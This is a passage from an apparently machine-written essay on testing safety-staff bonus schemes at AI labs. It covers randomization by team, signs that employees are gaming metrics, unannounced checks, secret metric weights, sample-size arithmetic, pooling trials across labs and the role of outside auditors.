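These counts are poor measures of value, since a comment on an experiment may be brilliant or useless. They can still reveal a change, and nobody has a reason to inflate them as long as they don't affect pay. A baseline longer than two quarters would be better.

The lab then draws lots to decide which teams start first, so that managers can't volunteer teams that were about to improve anyway. It should assign whole teams, because people who could earn the bonus might otherwise pass their unrewarded tasks to teammates who couldn't. Teams without the bonus could receive its average value as a fixed payment. The trial would then compare two ways of paying the same average amount, and the teams that start later would have less to resent.

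Suppose the teams with the bonus answered 40 requests for help in the quarter before it began and 30 in the quarter after, while the other teams went from 42 to 38. The number fell by 10 in the teams with the bonus and by 4 in the others, so the best estimate is that the bonus reduced it by 6. Counting the help each team gives is better than counting the help it gets. If the teams with the bonus stop helping, the other teams may do worse too, and comparing the two groups' results would understate the damage.

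At least two checks should be held-out measures that are unannounced and don't affect pay. One could be a set of new attacks written by outsiders, and another could be the grades for the ten projects. A separate check also exposed the cheating in Chicago's schools.

Before the trial starts, the lab writes down which result will end it and names someone whose pay doesn't depend on the scheme to make that decision. Otherwise the managers who designed the bonus will probably find reasons to keep it. Staff should also know from the beginning that the bonus is temporary, because withdrawing it without warning could itself do harm.

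### Signs of neglect and gaming

Each of the signs below can have an innocent cause, so a lab should treat them as reasons to look more closely.

| Sign | How to look for it | Innocent cause | How to tell the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results bunch just above a target | Compare the numbers just above and just below it | Staff worked harder to reach the target | See whether those results hold up later |
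| Incidents reclassified as minor | Track the share graded minor, and grades that staff changed after filing | Incidents became milder, or the definitions changed | Ask outsiders to regrade old and new reports with the dates removed |
| Score rises, but results on fresh tests stay flat | Run the old and new filters on the same new attacks | The new attacks are harder, or too few to show a gain | Use a larger set that matches the list more closely |
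| Fewer internal objections | Count objections per launch, including informal ones | Launches were safer, or teams settled concerns earlier | Survey staff anonymously about concerns they held back |
| Less help for other teams | Count requests for help and the share answered | Other teams needed less, or the helpers moved | See whether requests fell or only the answers did |

Suppose a lab rewards repairs finished within 48 hours, and it records 24 repairs in the last two hours before the deadline and 6 in the two hours after. If repair times were spread smoothly, about half of those 30 repairs would fall before the deadline, and chance would put 24 or more there less than once in a thousand times. The deadline clearly affected the records, but engineers may have stayed late to finish. If the repairs that just met the deadline fail twice as often as the others, the lab has better reason to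 suspect that someone closed them too early.

Staff can also shift work between bonus periods, for instance by holding back finished repairs once they have met this quarter's target. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites evidence of such timing games among software vendors and airlines, and of reclassification in Britain's health service. As with under-reported injuries in industry, the official count improves while the underlying problem stays the same.

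Fresh tests need to be large enough to detect improvement. If a filter blocks 94 of 100 new attacks, the margin of error is nearly five percentage points, so a real improvement from 94% to 99% could show up as no change. With 1,000 attacks, the margin is about 1.5 points.

Objections are rarer, so they are harder to interpret. A lab that averages six a year will have three or fewer in about 15% of years even if nobody has become more reluctant to object. Watching several signs also creates more false alarms. If five independent signs each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. The lab should therefore choose one main measure in advance to judge the trial by, and use the others to find out what is going wrong.

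### Announced and unannounced checks

Nobody can check everything a team does, so a lab has to decide whether to reveal what it will check. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses the same choice for school exams by comparing them to speed traps. If the police have few cars and hide them, drivers may decide the risk of a fine is negligible and speed everywhere. Announcing where the cars are would at least slow drivers on those roads. If the police have many cars or the fines are high, hidden cars slow drivers on every road.

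Suppose an evaluator should investigate 20 suspicious results each quarter, but finds each investigation worth the effort only if the expected reward is more than $1,000. The lab can afford to have an expert review five of the 20 investigations, and it pays the evaluator a reward for each review that finds thorough work.

| Reward per review passed | Investigations if the lab names the five in advance | Investigations if it picks five by lot afterwards |
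|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 5 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 5 | 20 |

When the lab picks at random, each investigation has a 25% chance of earning the reward. A $3,000 reward is worth $750 on average, so the evaluator does nothing. A $5,000 reward is worth $1,250, and the evaluator investigates everything. At $5,000, the lab pays $25,000 under either rule but gets four times as much work by keeping its choice secret.

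The answer also depends on the person. An evaluator who needs only $500 per investigation would do all 20 for a reward of $3,000, even without knowing which five the expert will review. Lazear concludes that incentives need to be concentrated on people who find the work burdensome, which means telling them exactly what the test requires. Most safety researchers presumably want to investigate suspicious results anyway and need little extra reward, so unannounced checks should work better for them than for reluctant workers.

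Random checks can also let a pay scheme cover some work that would otherwise go unmeasured. An expert might need two days to judge whether an evaluator tried hard enough to overturn a reassuring result. A lab couldn't spend that long on every test, but it could on one in ten.

### Keeping the weights secret

A lab with several metrics could instead hide the weight each one carries. Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict the questions. Publishing the weights makes it easier to concentrate on whatever counts most. Ederer and colleagues recount, for example, that American law schools tried to climb a ranking with a public formula by cutting their full-time intake and creating jobs for their own graduates.

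Their model has an employee with two measured tasks who finds one of them easier, while the employer doesn't know which. Each unit of the harder task takes λ times as much effort. If both metrics pay the same, the employee does only the easier task. Suppose the employer instead announces that a lottery will decide which metric counts. The chosen metric pays b per unit and the other pays nothing. An employee who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks, as insurance against an unlucky draw. If E is the amount of the easier task and H the amount of the harder one, the employee chooses them so that

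E + λH = b / (1 + λ)

E − H = ln(λ) / (rb)

where r is the employee's aversion to risk. The table takes λ = 1.2 and sets the rates of pay so that the total cost of effort is the same in every row. The last column assumes that the noise in each metric has a variance of 1 and is independent of the other's.

| Pay rule | Easier task | Harder task | Variance of pay caused by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
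| Both metrics pay 1 per unit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lottery, b = 2.2, r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 4.84 |
| Lottery, b = 2.2, r = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 4.84 |

Under the lottery, an employee who strongly dislikes risk splits effort almost evenly between the tasks. But the lottery also more than doubles the variance of pay caused by noise, because a single metric determines the whole bonus, and the lab would have to offer a higher salary to make up for that. Ederer and colleagues find that secret weights do best when the employer badly needs both tasks, the employee only slightly prefers one, and the metrics are precise. If the employer knows which task someone finds easier, it does better to publish the weights and pay more for the other task.

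Secret weights would probably be of little use to a rich lab. An uncertain bonus may not worry staff enough to change how they work, given the usual swings in the value of their shares. The method also needs a metric for every task. It could stop engineers from concentrating on one of two filter scores, but it would not encourage work that neither score records.

### What secrecy costs

Staff who can't see the weightings have to trust that the lab didn't set them afterwards to save money. The lab can reduce suspicion by publishing the possible weightings at the start of the year and letting staff watch the draw at the end. Random reviews need a similar safeguard, because a manager who picks the projects could target a critic.

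A different concern with held-out measures is that engineers may object less, or only in private conversations, if they discover that the lab has been secretly counting their objections. The lab can avoid most of this by telling staff that some checks are unannounced, which kinds of records they may draw on, and that it will report results only for teams, never for individuals. Private messages should be off limits. Staff would still not know which measures the lab is using or when, so they could not easily prepare for them the way nursing homes prepare for inspections.

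This compromise won't last, because people eventually work out what the lab is counting, particularly if those counts lead it to end a trial. Staff who like their bonus may then start sending other teams pointless offers of help. The lab should replace some of its held-out measures each year but keep at least one so it can compare results over time.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose the main measure is the grade for how hard a team tries to overturn its own results, and the lab wants to detect a drop of half a standard deviation. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. If each person's result were independent, the number needed in each group would be

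n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. A small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises this to 64.

Members of a team share a manager and a workload, so their results tend to move together. With teams of eight and a within-team correlation of 0.2, the lab has to multiply the number by

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4

which gives about 154 people, or 20 teams per group. A team of eight provides only as much information as 3.3 unrelated people. Larger teams don't help much, since even an enormous one would count as no more than five.

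Adjusting for a baseline can considerably reduce the number of teams a trial needs. If teams' averages before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is 0.7², or 49%.

| Design | People in both groups | Teams in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independent individuals | 128 | None |
| Teams of eight | 320 | 40 |
| Teams of eight with a good baseline | 160 | 20 |

Few labs publish how many safety staff they have. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute asked several of them how many technical staff were in their safety research teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a figure ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers.

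The best-known estimate of safety staffing, which Olson (2026) calls rough, is in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate is about 373 full-time safety staff across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but the count doesn't define a safety role. The summary also mentions reports of roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found the equivalent of 604 full-time technical staff across all the organisations it tracked, including nonprofits.

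A trial with 320 people would have needed 86% of the safety staff at the four companies combined, though the labs may well have hired more people since then. Even the version with a good baseline would have needed most of OpenAI's safety staff. Any particular bonus also suits only some of these people, since an interpretability researcher, for example, can't take part in a trial of pay for filter scores.

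### Running a trial with too few people

Suppose a lab has 80 safeguards engineers in ten teams and gives the bonus to five of the teams. Without a baseline to adjust for, a real drop of half a standard deviation would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in four. If the lab ends the scheme only when the evidence of harm is statistically significant, it will usually keep a harmful scheme.

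The lab could instead agree to end the scheme if the measured drop is larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. This rule would give the lab about a 76% chance of ending a scheme that causes a half-deviation drop, and about a 24% chance of ending a harmless one. Neglected safety work could do much more harm than losing a useful bonus, so the extra false alarms seem worth accepting. The lab should also end the scheme at once if anyone conceals a serious incident to earn the bonus.

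Introducing the scheme in stages gets more information from the same teams. With twelve teams, the lab could draw lots for the order and start three each quarter. It can then compare each team with its own earlier results, and use the teams still waiting to estimate the effect of lab-wide events, such as a rushed launch. But the last teams start nine months after the first, and no comparison group remains after that. Neglect that takes three years to appear, as it did among British doctors, would be very hard to detect. Keeping a few teams out of the scheme for longer would help.

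Teams also have to last until the end of the trial, and at AI labs they often don't. OpenAI split up its six-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members into research and product teams, as 苗 reported in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (2026). If that happened during a trial, the lab should keep counting the members under their original team, because dropping them could hide the bonus's effect.

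Four labs with ten teams each would have the 40 teams that the full trial requires. Each lab would draw lots to decide which of its teams get the bonus, then calculate the difference in scores between teams with and without it. Averaging the four differences would keep one lab's generally higher scores from distorting the result. The labs would need similar bonuses and the same held-out measures, which would be hard to get competitors to agree to. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other about pay, so an independent body would have to collect the data and release only combined results.

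Such a body may soon exist. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027. Pay would be a new subject for it, but it could at least set common definitions of "incident" and "objection", which any pooled trial would need.

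An outside auditor can make a small trial's result more believable, though not more precise. The auditor could draw the lots, keep the held-out measures, regrade incident reports and decide whether the result meets the agreed condition for ending the scheme. The usual terms for outside testers are too restrictive for this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the longest continuous access any company reported giving a tester before a release was between two and three weeks, while a pay trial lasts at least a year. OpenAI also told the institute that testers need the company's approval to publish pre-release results.

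Evaluators who work inside a lab for long periods would be better placed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will accept such evaluators even if its rivals don't. Their contract for a pay trial should set the fee in advance, regardless of what they find, and let them share the results with staff without management's approval.
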